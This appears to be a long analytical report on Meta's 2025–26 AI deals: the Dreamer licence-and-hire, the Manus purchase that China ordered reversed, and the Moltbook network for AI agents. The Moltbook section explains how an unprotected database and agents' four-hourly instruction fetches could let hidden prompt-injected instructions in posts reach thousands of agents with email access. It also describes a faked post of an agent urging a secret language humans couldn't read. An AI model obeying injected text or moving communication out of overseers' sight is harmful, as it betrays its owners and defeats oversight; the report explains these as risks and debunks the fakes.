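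Without a price for the Dreamer deal, it is again hard to tell whether the licence affected Meta's duty to notify. If the deal was worth less than $133.9 million, Meta could have bought the company outright without filing, so the licence would have made no difference to notification. If Meta paid close to the old $500 million valuation, an ordinary purchase would very likely have required a filing, and the choice of a licence may have mattered.

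### What the FTC has done about these deals

On January 15, 2026, before Meta hired the Dreamer team, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference in California that the agency could examine talent deals even when companies hadn't filed for review, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). He used the phrase "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor" to describe his worry that large companies might hire skilled people mainly to keep them from rivals.

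Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said the next day that the agency was beginning to examine acqui-hires to make sure companies weren't using them to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). He ruled out a single rule for all such deals but said the agency might issue guidance in the coming months. He also partly blamed the previous administration, saying its hostility to acquisitions had encouraged companies to find other structures.

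In February three Democratic senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, called these deals "de facto mergers" and asked both agencies to scrutinise them and to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law.

On March 25, two days after the Dreamer announcement, the agencies reported in the FTC's *Request for Public Comment* (2026) that there had been an increase in unreported deals that in practice eliminate a competitor. Some of these deals combined licences with hiring and left the startup "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies asked whether the existing rules covered such deals adequately and said they were considering changes, including for some non-exclusive licences. They must have been drafting the request well before March 23, so it was hardly a response to Dreamer, but it describes Dreamer's situation rather well.

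The request drew more than 50 comments by the May 26 deadline, according to Haynes Boone's *HSR Update* (2026). Engine, which lobbies for startups, worried that a broad definition would catch routine hiring and licensing. It also argued in *The FTC and DOJ Want to Rewrite Merger Filing Rules* that when regulators make ordinary acquisitions slower and less certain, founders turn to the remaining exits, including this kind of deal. That is a fair point about incentives and close to Ferguson's own, but it also supports the suspicion that companies choose the structure partly because it avoids review.

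The FTC said it would propose revised notification rules by the end of 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Pre-2025 HSR rules to stay in place for now* (2026). As of July, Goodwin had found no US enforcement action against any deal of this type, and took this as a sign that the agencies may find such deals hard to challenge without evidence of deliberate avoidance.

The Justice Department may be looking for that evidence at Nvidia. It opened an investigation soon after the company announced its Groq deal in December 2025, and has asked whether Nvidia designed the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Reuters values the deal at $17 billion, and Goodwin values it at $20 billion. The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. By the time anyone could undo such a deal, the engineers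 would have been working for their new employer for months, and no regulator can order them to go back.

### Was Meta avoiding review?

Meta licensed Dreamer's technology instead of buying the company, "likely" to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to The Decoder, which did not cite anyone at either company for this. The inference is reasonable, because the structure does have that effect and Meta had reason to be wary. In January 2026 the FTC had appealed after losing its case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, so Meta was still defending acquisitions it had made more than a decade earlier.

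Companies also use this structure for ordinary reasons, including speed. *The Daily Dish*, published by the American Action Forum, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, stresses how quickly a company can put new employees to work when it hires them this way. In March 2026 Meta had no personal agent on sale and was behind schedule on a language model, so saving a few months would have mattered.

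Meta also had little use for Dreamer as a company. Buying it would have meant taking on its promises to toolmakers, its obligations to beta users and responsibility for any past leak of their data, for a product Meta might not keep. Hiring the staff avoided most of that. The licence protected Meta against a claim that its new employees had copied their old work, which is useful even if Meta never uses Dreamer's code. An exclusive licence would have added little, since the people best able to help anyone else use the technology now worked at Meta.

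The founders and their backers had their own reasons to accept. Latent Space's hosts, who loved the product, thought that building any consumer AI business would be "a long slog" and that Meta's help in reaching consumers was very welcome. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks and an early backer of Dreamer, told Bloomberg that the biggest challenge for an AI startup was "shifting sands". When a small company rents its models from larger ones, those suppliers can add its best features to their own products. Investors in that position may have preferred a modest profit after 16 months to another funding round.

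These reasons explain the hiring and the licence quite well, but they don't rule out The Decoder's explanation, since Meta could have chosen the structure both for speed and to avoid regulatory review. Meta's other deals are some evidence against a general policy of avoiding review, since it had agreed to buy Moltbook outright that same month and Manus in December. Manus cost far more than the notification threshold, but it was based in Singapore, and US rules exempt some purchases of foreign companies. Meta's internal discussions of how to structure the Dreamer deal would be better evidence, but they are not public.

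## Manus: a $2 billion purchase that China reversed

Meta owned Manus for about eight months at most. It bought the company outright on December 29, 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Four months later the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase, even though Manus had moved to Singapore the previous summer. By September 2026 the founders were running Manus independently again. Meta had taken over a working business with fast-growing revenue, so it had much more to give back than if it had only hired the team and licensed the technology, as it did with Dreamer.

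### What Manus sold

The startup Butterfly Effect launched Manus as an invitation-only beta in March 2025. Manus was a general agent that took a job described in ordinary words and returned a result. Fortune (2025) lists screening résumés, planning trips and analysing share portfolios among its uses. Dreamer's users made apps they could keep and share, while a Manus user typically wanted a single report or spreadsheet.

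Like Dreamer, Manus relied on other companies' models. According to The Decoder, it launched with several agents working together, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and open-source tools such as Browser Use, which lets a model operate a web browser. Browser Use turns a page into text with a numbered list of links and buttons, the model picks a number, and Browser Use clicks that item.

Each job ran on a virtual machine, where the agent could browse, edit files and run code. When it announced the sale, Manus said its agent had created more than 80 million of these machines and processed more than 147 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. That is about 1.8 million tokens per machine, many times more than an ordinary chat. Much of this was probably the same text processed again, because an agent usually rereads the record of its work before each new step.

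### A job from start to finish

Suppose a recruiter uploads a compressed folder of 40 résumés and asks for a ranked list of candidates for an accounting job. An agent like Manus starts a new virtual machine and copies the folder onto it. It then drafts a plan to unpack the files, decide what to look for, read each résumé, check what it can and put the results in a spreadsheet.

The model writes a command to unpack the folder, and the machine runs it and returns a list of files. Three are scanned pictures rather than text, which the plan didn't allow for, so the model writes a short program to convert them to text, runs it and looks at the output. It then goes through the résumés and saves its notes on each candidate to a file. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so without notes it might have lost the details of the first candidate by the time it reached the fortieth.

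One applicant gives a professional licence number, so the agent opens the browser, finds the public register of accountants and looks up the number. If the register is down, it can try again later or mark the licence as unchecked. Finally, it writes code to build the spreadsheet, checks that it has 40 rows and delivers the file. The agent keeps working even if the recruiter shuts her laptop after the first minute.

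She would also have missed any bad decision the agent made along the way. If it chose early on to mark people down for gaps in their employment, the ranking would reflect that choice without showing it, and she might have to read the résumés herself to notice.

### Revenue and price

In December 2025 Manus announced that it had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. It had started charging eight months earlier, according to Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage*. Fortune also reports a run rate of $125 million, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Manus was taking in a little over $10 million a month. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* puts Manus's growth at 20% a month, which would triple revenue in about six months.

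These figures came from Manus itself and don't show whether it made money. Manus had to pay for the models it used. If its 147 trillion tokens cost an average of 50 cents per million, which is only a guess, the bill would have been about $74 million. Meta had its own data centres and was training its own model, so it could reasonably hope to run the same service for less.

Meta did not disclose what it paid for Manus, according to *Meta Platforms acquisition of Manus AI*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised Meta. People familiar with the deal said it valued Manus at more than $2 billion and that the two sides agreed to it in about 10 days, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025). *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* gives an upper figure of $2.5 billion. Even at $2 billion, Meta paid 20 times the annual value of Manus's subscriptions.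 That would be a very high price for most businesses, but less so for one that might triple in size by the summer.

### From Beijing and Wuhan to Singapore

Xiao Hong and others founded the company in Beijing in 2022. According to Lv's *China Orders Meta to Unwind USD2 Billion Takeover of AI Startup Manus*, they started work on the Manus agent in October 2024 with a team drawn mainly from Chinese universities, and finished it in Beijing and Wuhan. In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued the company at $500 million. Earlier backers included the Chinese internet group Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG.

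The company announced in June that it would move its headquarters to Singapore and operate through a Singapore company. In July it laid off most of its 120 employees in China and moved the remaining 40 or so to Singapore. It also emptied its Chinese social media accounts and blocked visitors with Chinese internet addresses from its website.

Chinese technology companies often move like this to cope with conflicting restrictions from Beijing and Washington, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a note by the American law firm O'Melveny. A company in Singapore can more easily attract American investors and foreign customers. Withers, another law firm, calls the practice "Singapore washing", and a Chinese expression for it compares moving abroad to taking a bath.

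By the time of the sale, Manus was on paper a Singaporean company, and Meta tried to remove its remaining ties to China. A Meta spokesperson said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would end its services and operations in China, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). These assurances would have suited American critics of Chinese technology, but officials in Beijing could have seen them as an admission of what China was about to lose.

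### What Meta wanted it for

Meta planned to keep selling Manus as a subscription and build its technology into Meta's own products. Manus hoped to extend the service to "the millions of businesses and billions of people on Meta’s platforms". *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that Meta began adding the technology to its chatbots and to its services on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

Business users could connect Manus to Ads Manager, the software that companies use to buy and track advertisements on Meta's apps. A shop owner could then ask the agent to compare last month's advertisements, look up what competitors were charging and draft a new budget. Advertising brought in $55.0 billion of Meta's $56.3 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to the company's quarterly filing (Meta (2026)). At that rate, Meta's advertising business takes in about as much in five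 hours as Manus would in a year at its December rate of $125 million. An agent that led advertisers to spend even slightly more could therefore have been worth far more to Meta than Manus's subscriptions.

The consumer plan was less specific. A general agent inside Meta's chatbot could have planned trips or compared products for people who had never heard of Manus. But Manus's revenue came from people who paid for work such as research and data analysis, so it had not shown that Instagram's users wanted an agent. At the end of 2025, Meta's rebuilt AI division lacked a team that had already sold an agent to a large number of people, and Manus gave Meta one.

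### How the deal came apart

On January 8, 2026, ten days after the announcement, Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said the ministry and other departments would assess whether the purchase complied with laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

Meta already owned the company by then. Caixin reports that the deal closed in late December, and Manus has since said that Meta acquired it on December 29. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* says the deal closed in 2026, and TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) calls it a proposed acquisition that fell through. Manus's own date deserves more weight, partly because the company later used it to decide which customers' data it had to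 delete.

In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao, the company's chief scientist, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules. Both were based in Singapore, but after the meetings the authorities told them they could not leave China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

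On April 27, the NDRC prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to cancel the transaction, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. The decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The next day, the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had set a preliminary deadline of several weeks and wanted Manus's Chinese assets returned to their original state, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*.

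The separation took longer than that. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. In a memo, Meta told employees to move existing work onto its own systems and said it was "sunsetting" Manus, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting.

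Manus's customers saw little of this. The service had kept adding features since the April order, including data from Similarweb, which measures website traffic, and functions from the e-commerce company Shopify. Bloomberg (2026) reported that users could still connect Manus to Ads Manager and Instagram in June. Manus's staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, so they may have been working near Meta employees even after Meta cut off their access to its data.

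The buyback also had to be funded. Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG had already received their share of Meta's payment. On June 11 Stan reported that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion. Eight days later The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) cited a report by The Information that early investors, including those three, planned to buy Manus for $2 billion. The two sums may be part of the same plan, in which the founders would raise new money and the early investors would return some of what they had received, but this is a guess.

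Manus told its users on August 11 that it would soon be independent, and announced on September 1 that it was. Xiao, Ji and their co-founder Zhang Tao remained in charge.

### China's claim over a Singapore company

Neither the buyer nor the seller appeared to be Chinese. According to a legal analysis published by Chambers, the buyer was a Delaware company listed in the United States, and the publicly known seller was Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. of Singapore. The NDRC did not state which law gave it authority over them. Lawyers inferred that it had used China's Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, because the office that issued the order handles reviews under those rules. O'Melveny says China had never before used the rules to undo a completed deal.

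UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator* reproduces the measures in English. They took effect in January 2021 and cover foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" within China that may affect national security. A foreign buyer must report a deal in advance if the deal would give it control of a business in a listed field, such as important information technology, internet services or "key technologies". Owning more than half the shares counts as control.

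The review office then has 15 working days to decide whether to examine the deal, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special one. The three stages total 105 working days, or about five months, and the office can extend the last one. The parties must not go ahead in the meantime, so Meta and Manus, who had agreed in about 10 days, would have had to wait until roughly the following summer. The April order closely matches Article 12, which requires parties to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation if the office prohibits an investment they have already made.

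But buying a Singapore company is not obviously an investment "within" China. The most conventional argument that it was one is that Manus still had assets or operations there. Buying a foreign company that owns a Chinese business is clearly an indirect investment in China. The Wall Street Journal's report refers to Chinese assets, and Meta's promise to end Manus's operations in China suggests that some remained in December. There can't have been much left, though, because Manus had laid off most of its Chinese staff and its original Chinese entity no longer existed, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

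A second argument treats the company's move out of China and its sale as one transaction. CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction*, a Chinese legal analysis, says the deal falls within the rules because it involved transferring domestic AI assets abroad and ultimately selling them to Meta. This argument is strongest if the founders moved in order to sell to a foreign buyer. They may have, but the dates offer little evidence that they planned to sell to Meta, because the company left China about six months before the sale, which took 10 days to negotiate.

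Under Morgan Lewis's interpretation, the broadest, the NDRC focused on where the team had developed the technology and gained its expertise, and on how the intellectual property had left the original Chinese company, rather than on the Singapore company. O'Melveny saw a hint of this in the wording of the order, which prohibited investment in the Manus "project" without naming a company. If China is claiming authority on these grounds, a startup that did its early work there can't escape it by moving abroad. Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, listed jurisdiction as an open question after the order, and it remains open because the NDRC has not published its reasoning.

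### Why China used the investment rules

The commerce ministry had started with export controls, which several Chinese lawyers thought Manus might have broken. Liu Anbang of DeHeng Law Offices told the news service Yicai that the central question was whether Manus's core technology was on China's list of restricted exports. He said a company can export technology by moving engineers or sharing code, and may need a licence for either. Xia Bikang of Yenlex Partners thought the problem might have begun with Manus's move to Singapore, and that Meta's purchase had put it under a "magnifying glass".

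Manus launched on an American model, so it was not obvious what Chinese technology it had exported. Any restricted technology would have to be in the software around the model. According to an AI-generated summary that accompanies Caixin's article, Zhan Kai of Yuanda Partners thought the export list might cover the parts of that software that handle planning, calling tools and improving memory. Agent startups everywhere build these same parts, so applying the list broadly could affect many companies besides Manus.

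O'Melveny notes, however, that export controls don't give the Chinese government power to reverse a change of ownership. China could also have used its antitrust law, but the competition regulator would have had to find evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasons. The investment rules let the NDRC undo the purchase quickly without doing either.

Meta maintained that the deal complied with the law. Its argument was reasonable, because the company it bought was based in Singapore, had closed its website to Chinese users and had dismissed most of its Chinese staff. But the measures contain no procedure for appeal, and China did not need to persuade a foreign court. Tencent, whose main business is in China, also had a strong reason to cooperate. Meta could have refused to sell, but two of the company's founders, its chief executive and chief scientist, were in China and could not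 leave to work for Meta.

### Protection, bargaining or a warning

Chinese lawyers and officials mostly said the order was meant to protect technology. Xia told Yicai that the review was partly meant to stop key technologies from leaking abroad. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that Beijing had earlier called the purchase a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out the country's technology base. Chinese state media had celebrated Manus as the next DeepSeek (the Chinese laboratory whose models surprised the world in early 2025), so losing it to an American company within a year would have been embarrassing as well as damaging.

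A person briefed on the NDRC's thinking, however, told the Financial Times that because a finished deal was hard to undo, the order was more about warning others and gaining leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. BISI's *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* reports that some observers also considered the order largely symbolic because the money and technology had already moved.

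The order had practical effects. Meta was still separating its systems from Manus's in June, and Manus was deleting data in late August, long after April's announcement had served its purpose as a threat. If Beijing had mainly wanted a bargaining chip, it might have traded the order for something or let the matter drop. But China may have hoped for a concession and not gotten one. The source was probably right about the warning, at least, since a government's threat to reverse finished deals is more convincing after it has reversed one.

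Founders seem to have understood it that way. The Next Web reported that Chinese technology workers told the Washington Post the case revealed "a new red line". *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* says founders and investors were cancelling plans to move abroad, sell their companies or raise money in the United States and Europe, but doesn't say how many. Such decisions are hard to count because a founder who abandons a move to Singapore has no reason to announce it.

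China's wider policy also supports the view that the order was meant as a warning. Shortly before the order, Reuters reported that Beijing would require technology companies to get government approval before accepting American capital. New rules on outward investment followed, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows*. A government that wanted to keep AI companies at home would have had good reason to make an example of the best-known one that left. Discouraging others from leaving would also help protect Chinese technology, so the two explanations may not be rivals.

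### What Meta recovered

The buyers planned to pay $2 billion, about what Meta had reportedly paid. The founders and investors bought the company back, according to early reports of the October funding round. These include *Efter stoppad Meta-affär* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish account that cites France 24. Neither Meta nor Manus has announced the final price, so it is unclear whether Meta recovered all its money, or who paid for the months of salaries, computing and legal work between the two sales.

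Meta's accounts don't settle the question. Its goodwill, the amount it paid for companies beyond the value of the assets it could separately identify, rose from $20.7 billion at the end of 2024 to $24.5 billion a year later, according to balance sheets collected by edgar.tools. Manus probably accounts for much of the $3.9 billion increase, since its price was high and it had few physical assets, but the balance sheet doesn't divide the total by deal, and Meta bought other companies that year.

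At the end of March 2026, Meta still owed $2.17 billion for businesses and intangible assets it had acquired, up from $159 million a year earlier, according to its first-quarter filing. The amount is very close to the reported price of Manus, but Bloomberg's sources said that several of the main investors had already received their money. Part of the debt could be delayed payments to Manus's founders and staff, which buyers often use to keep people from leaving. It could equally relate to other deals, since the filing doesn't itemise it.

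What happened to the technology is even less clear. According to BISI's analysis, Chinese rules would require Meta to return ownership of the technology and remove related products and data from its systems. The June memo shows Meta's employees moving off Manus, but not what Meta did with any Manus code already in its own products. An order also couldn't remove what Meta's engineers had learned from working with the Manus team for five months.

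### What users had to delete

As part of the separation from Meta, Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete data that certain users had created on or after December 29, the day of Meta's purchase. It cited regulatory requirements "in specific jurisdictions", which it did not name. Affected users had until the morning of August 23, Singapore time, to back up their data. They then lost access to their accounts for two days and could restore their data from August 25.

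Deleting users' data and then letting them put it straight back may have solved a legal problem for Manus. If users carried their own files across, the newly independent company would not directly receive data from the period when Meta owned it. Manus hasn't explained its reasoning, so this is only one possibility. It did say that the deletion had nothing to do with a security breach.

The company treated subscriptions similarly. According to Subscription Insider, it cancelled the subscriptions of some affected customers who had signed up after the purchase, refunded part of their payment and gave them free access until the deletion. Others kept their subscriptions. Manus promised bonuses to people who restored their data, which suggests it worried that many wouldn't. Someone who had used Manus for a single report in February might easily have ignored the emails and lost the work.

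### Who owns Manus now

Butterfly Effect is again Manus's parent company, and its owners include the founders and the investors who took part in the buyback. On October 8 it announced a funding round of more than $500 million, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also contributed, according to *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne with the headline figure in Singapore dollars. Benchmark, the American firm that led the 2025 round, is not among the investors named in the buyback or the new round.

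The round reportedly valued Manus at $4 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). If that includes the new money, the new investors got about 12.5% of the company for $500 million. How the founders, employees and earlier investors split the rest is not public.

It is also uncertain whether Manus will become a Chinese company. In June, The Business Times reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August, the company told users that it stored their data in the United States and Singapore. China forced out the American owner, but it isn't clear how much of the company has returned to China. Its known investors are now mostly Chinese firms or firms with Chinese roots.

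Manus grew quickly during these events. Its annual recurring revenue was between $400 million and $500 million by the end of June 2026, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report *Manus恢复“单身”身价再涨，但战场已“大变天”* (2026), which attributes the figure to Caixin and The Information. That is four to five times the $100 million announced in December 2025 and implies growth of 24% to 28% a month, slightly faster than the 20% reported at the time of the sale.

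| | Value of Manus | Annual revenue at the time | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's purchase, December 2025 | about $2 billion | $100 million | 20 |
| Planned buyback, June 2026 | $2 billion | $400–500 million | 4–5 |
| New funding round, October 2026 | $4 billion (reported) | about $500 million | 8 |

If the buyers paid $2 billion as planned, they got a bargain, because investors valued the company at twice that within four months. Meta may have recovered its money, but it lost the increase in value during its ownership. The buyers were in a strong position because Meta had to sell and few other bidders could have satisfied Beijing.

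It's hard to say how much of the growth Meta caused. Meta's name and the links to Instagram and Ads Manager could have attracted customers, but Manus was already growing by 20% a month before the sale. The June figure also predates the August cancellations, so it may include subscriptions that were later cancelled. In October, AsiaOne reported annualised revenue of about $500 million, but it isn't clear which month that figure reflects.

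The new owners were also buying a company that faced more competition. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had all released their own agents by the autumn. On September 28 Manus released version 2.0 of its agent and a separate personal agent app called Cue. Manus was now also competing with Meta, which had bought it to help sell agents and had launched its own agent, Muse, less than three weeks earlier.

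## Moltbook: a social network for AI agents

On March 10, 2026, while China was still reviewing the Manus purchase, Meta bought Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit whose members were supposed to be AI agents. Members posted, commented and voted in topic forums called "submolts", while humans could only watch. Matt Schlicht had opened the site six weeks earlier, on January 28, and had his own AI assistant write all the code.

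Andrej Karpathy, one of Dreamer's early investors, called Moltbook one of the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen, then soon afterwards called it "a dumpster fire", according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

### The software behind the agents

Most of Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, the chat-controlled framework that Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. The site's name comes from Moltbot, one of OpenClaw's earlier names. A person installs OpenClaw on a computer they control and connects it to a language model such as Claude or GPT. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) reported that people were buying small Mac computers just to run OpenClaw, so that a mistake couldn't ruin their main machine, but were still connecting it to their private email.

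Owners set up their agents with plain text files. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) lists several, including SOUL, USER and an optional memory file. Owners can also add "skills", which are written instructions for a particular job, sometimes bundled with small programs. A timer called the heartbeat activates the agent at intervals to work through a list of recurring tasks, so it can act without being sent a message.

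### How an agent joined

Moltbook used the skills and the heartbeat. An owner sent their agent a link to Moltbook's skill, and the agent followed the instructions to register a name and a short description. It then received a key, which worked as its password, and a claim link to pass to its owner. The owner posted a verification message on X, and Moltbook showed the owner's X profile with the agent's. A copy of the instructions, Playbooks' *moltbook skill*, limits each X account to one bot and says that humans "own their bot's behavior".

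The agent also added Moltbook to its heartbeat. Whenever at least four hours had passed since its last visit, it fetched fresh instructions from the site and followed them. It might read its feed, reply to somebody or write a post. Owners could also give it orders, such as "Post about what we did today".

Willison found a lot of science fiction on the site, with agents pondering their own consciousness, but also some useful advice. One agent explained how its owner had given it control of his Android phone to open apps and scroll through TikTok, and linked to a guide for doing the same. On January 30 the homepage listed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts, so at least nine in ten agents had not posted.

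Willison also noted that whoever controlled the site could send new instructions every four hours to thousands of agents, many of which could read their owners' email. He hoped nobody would ever hack the site. The next day, 404 Media reported that anyone could take over any agent's account.

### The open database

Security researcher Jameson O'Reilly and the cloud security company Wiz independently found that Moltbook's database was unprotected. It lacked the rules that limit visitors to the records they are entitled to see, so Wiz's researchers could read and change all of it without logging in, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. O'Reilly described the agents' keys and their links to their owners as "sitting there completely unprotected", according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*.

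The database held the keys of all 1.5 million registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some conversations, agents had shared passwords for unrelated services, including OpenAI's. Most of the email addresses belonged to people waiting for a planned product for developers. Cyprus Mail reports just over 6,000 addresses, possibly because it counts only those of the agents' owners.

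An agent's key worked only on Moltbook, so a stranger who had one could post as that agent but could not use it to get into the owner's computer. The ability to edit posts was more dangerous, because language models sometimes follow instructions in text they read, a weakness called prompt injection. Someone could have hidden instructions in a popular post that thousands of agents would read. Wiz described this as a risk but did not report that anyone had done it.

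Schlicht's team closed the holes with Wiz's help in a little over three hours. It took four rounds of fixes because the researchers kept finding more holes. After the team had blocked access to the private records, for example, Wiz could still rewrite any post on the site. Schlicht then reset every agent's key.

### Who was posting

Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each, and concluded that Moltbook was largely humans operating fleets of bots. That average is hard to reconcile with the limit of one bot per X account. Perhaps most of the accounts had no owner, since a simple program could register any number of them, and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional. Either way, far fewer agents took part than the homepage suggested. Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million by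 the time of the sale, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 active ones, even after an update in October.

Anyone with modest technical skill could also write a post and submit it under an agent's name without breaking into anything, because Moltbook had no way to check that a post came from an AI. In February, Moltbook added a puzzle that only a language model could solve quickly, but a person could have a model solve it.

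A person using an agent's stolen credentials wrote the most alarming post, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. The post seemed to show an agent urging others to invent a secret language that humans couldn't read. Fortune (2026) cites a researcher who investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes other fakes, including a post in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details. Some people also had money at stake, because a cryptocurrency token called MOLT rose more than 1,800% within a day as the site became famous.

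A post in which an agent says it wants privacy could therefore come from a person, an agent whose owner told it what to write, or an agent acting on its own. Readers can't tell which, so a single striking post provides almost no evidence of what agents do on their own. Even a post by an agent acting on its own would prove less than it seems to, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human conversation, including Reddit's, and as Fortune points out, people there often suggest moving to private messages.

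Studies of the whole site are better evidence, but they have the same weakness. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that a language model controlled every participant, which Wiz's findings cast doubt on. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that its researchers did not confirm this. The busiest account in that study posted 6,384 times in 15 days, on average about once every three and a half minutes, day and night. No person posts at that rate, but a very simple program can, even one that doesn't choose what to say.

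De Marzo and his colleagues found that activity on Moltbook followed many of the statistical patterns of human forums, such as a few members writing a large share of the posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the resemblance was shallow, and that agents produced what looked like social media without any sustained exchange.

TechRadar cites a CNBC report that humans seemed to direct each interaction. That probably overstates human control, because the heartbeat let agents read and post without a new instruction each time. Many agents presumably did so, but nobody has measured how many. There is little sign that they were planning anything together.

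### An always-on directory

Meta didn't disclose what it paid for Moltbook. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, started at MSL on March 16, a week before Wang announced the Dreamer hire.

In a public statement, Meta praised the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory", and Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) treated the phrase as a clue to what had interested the company. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, wrote in an internal post that Moltbook had established "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*.

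Suppose Priya wants a roofer called Tom to look at a leak, and each has an agent that can see their calendar. Priya's agent looks Tom up in the directory. His entry shows which agent acts for him and how to reach it. If Tom's agent runs on a laptop that is asleep, an always-on directory can hold the request until the laptop wakes.

Tom's agent now has to check that the other agent is really Priya's. Priya's agent gets a temporary code from the directory and sends it to Tom's agent, which passes it back to the directory. The directory confirms that the code belongs to an agent that Priya has claimed. Priya's agent checks Tom's in the same way, so that it doesn't give her address to an impostor. Without seeing the rest of each other's calendars, the agents then compare free times, settle on Thursday at four and add the visit to both calendars.

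Moltbook had rough versions of some of these parts. Apidog's *How to Use Moltbook API for AI Agents*, a guide for programmers, lists commands for issuing and checking temporary codes, and for approving or rejecting requests to talk privately. According to AgentBets, another service that checked a code would learn the agent's name, its post count, its score from other members' votes and whether it was verified.

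That might help Tom's agent turn away a spammer, but it wouldn't show whether Priya had allowed her agent to agree to a $200 call-out fee. A message on X also proves only that somebody with an X account has claimed the agent, not that this person is the Priya with the leaking roof. Until Moltbook repaired its database, anybody could have been behind even a verified agent.

### An idea, or two people and some publicity

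TechRadar argues that Meta bought Moltbook for a way to establish agents' identities, not for the social network itself. Shah's post and Meta's business both support this. Many shops and their customers already find each other through Meta's apps. If their agents also deal with each other, they will need to tell a shop's real agent from a fake one, and the company that runs the directory of agents could become very hard to avoid.

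But Meta hardly needed Moltbook for that. Temporary codes that confirm somebody's identity are an old technique, and Meta has long used something similar to let people log in to other websites with their Facebook accounts. Those accounts, with their records of who knows whom, would also be a better foundation for a directory than a message on X. Moltbook's own system had just leaked every key it had issued. A buyer's press statement is also weak evidence of its motives, because it has to give some reason for the purchase, and it would not have sounded good to say that Meta bought Moltbook for the attention it was getting.

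Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said before the deal that he didn't find Moltbook "particularly interesting", though he was amused by the humans sneaking in. Cyprus Mail reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI thought Moltbook might be a passing fad but said OpenClaw was not.

The publicity can't have been worth much to Meta, because so much of the coverage was about fake posts and the leak. Meta more likely bought Moltbook for its founders. They had drawn the field's attention within days with a site coded by an AI assistant, and Meta wanted people who could quickly find out what agents might be good for. They had also thought about how agents would find each other, so Shah's statement may have been sincere even if Meta had no use for the code. A price of a few million dollars would suggest a hiring bonus, while a few hundred million would be hard to explain without some larger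 plan for the directory.

### Moltbook under Meta

Within days of the sale, Moltbook rewrote its terms of service. The new terms required users to be at least 13 and to take full responsibility for what their agents did, Digital Today reported.

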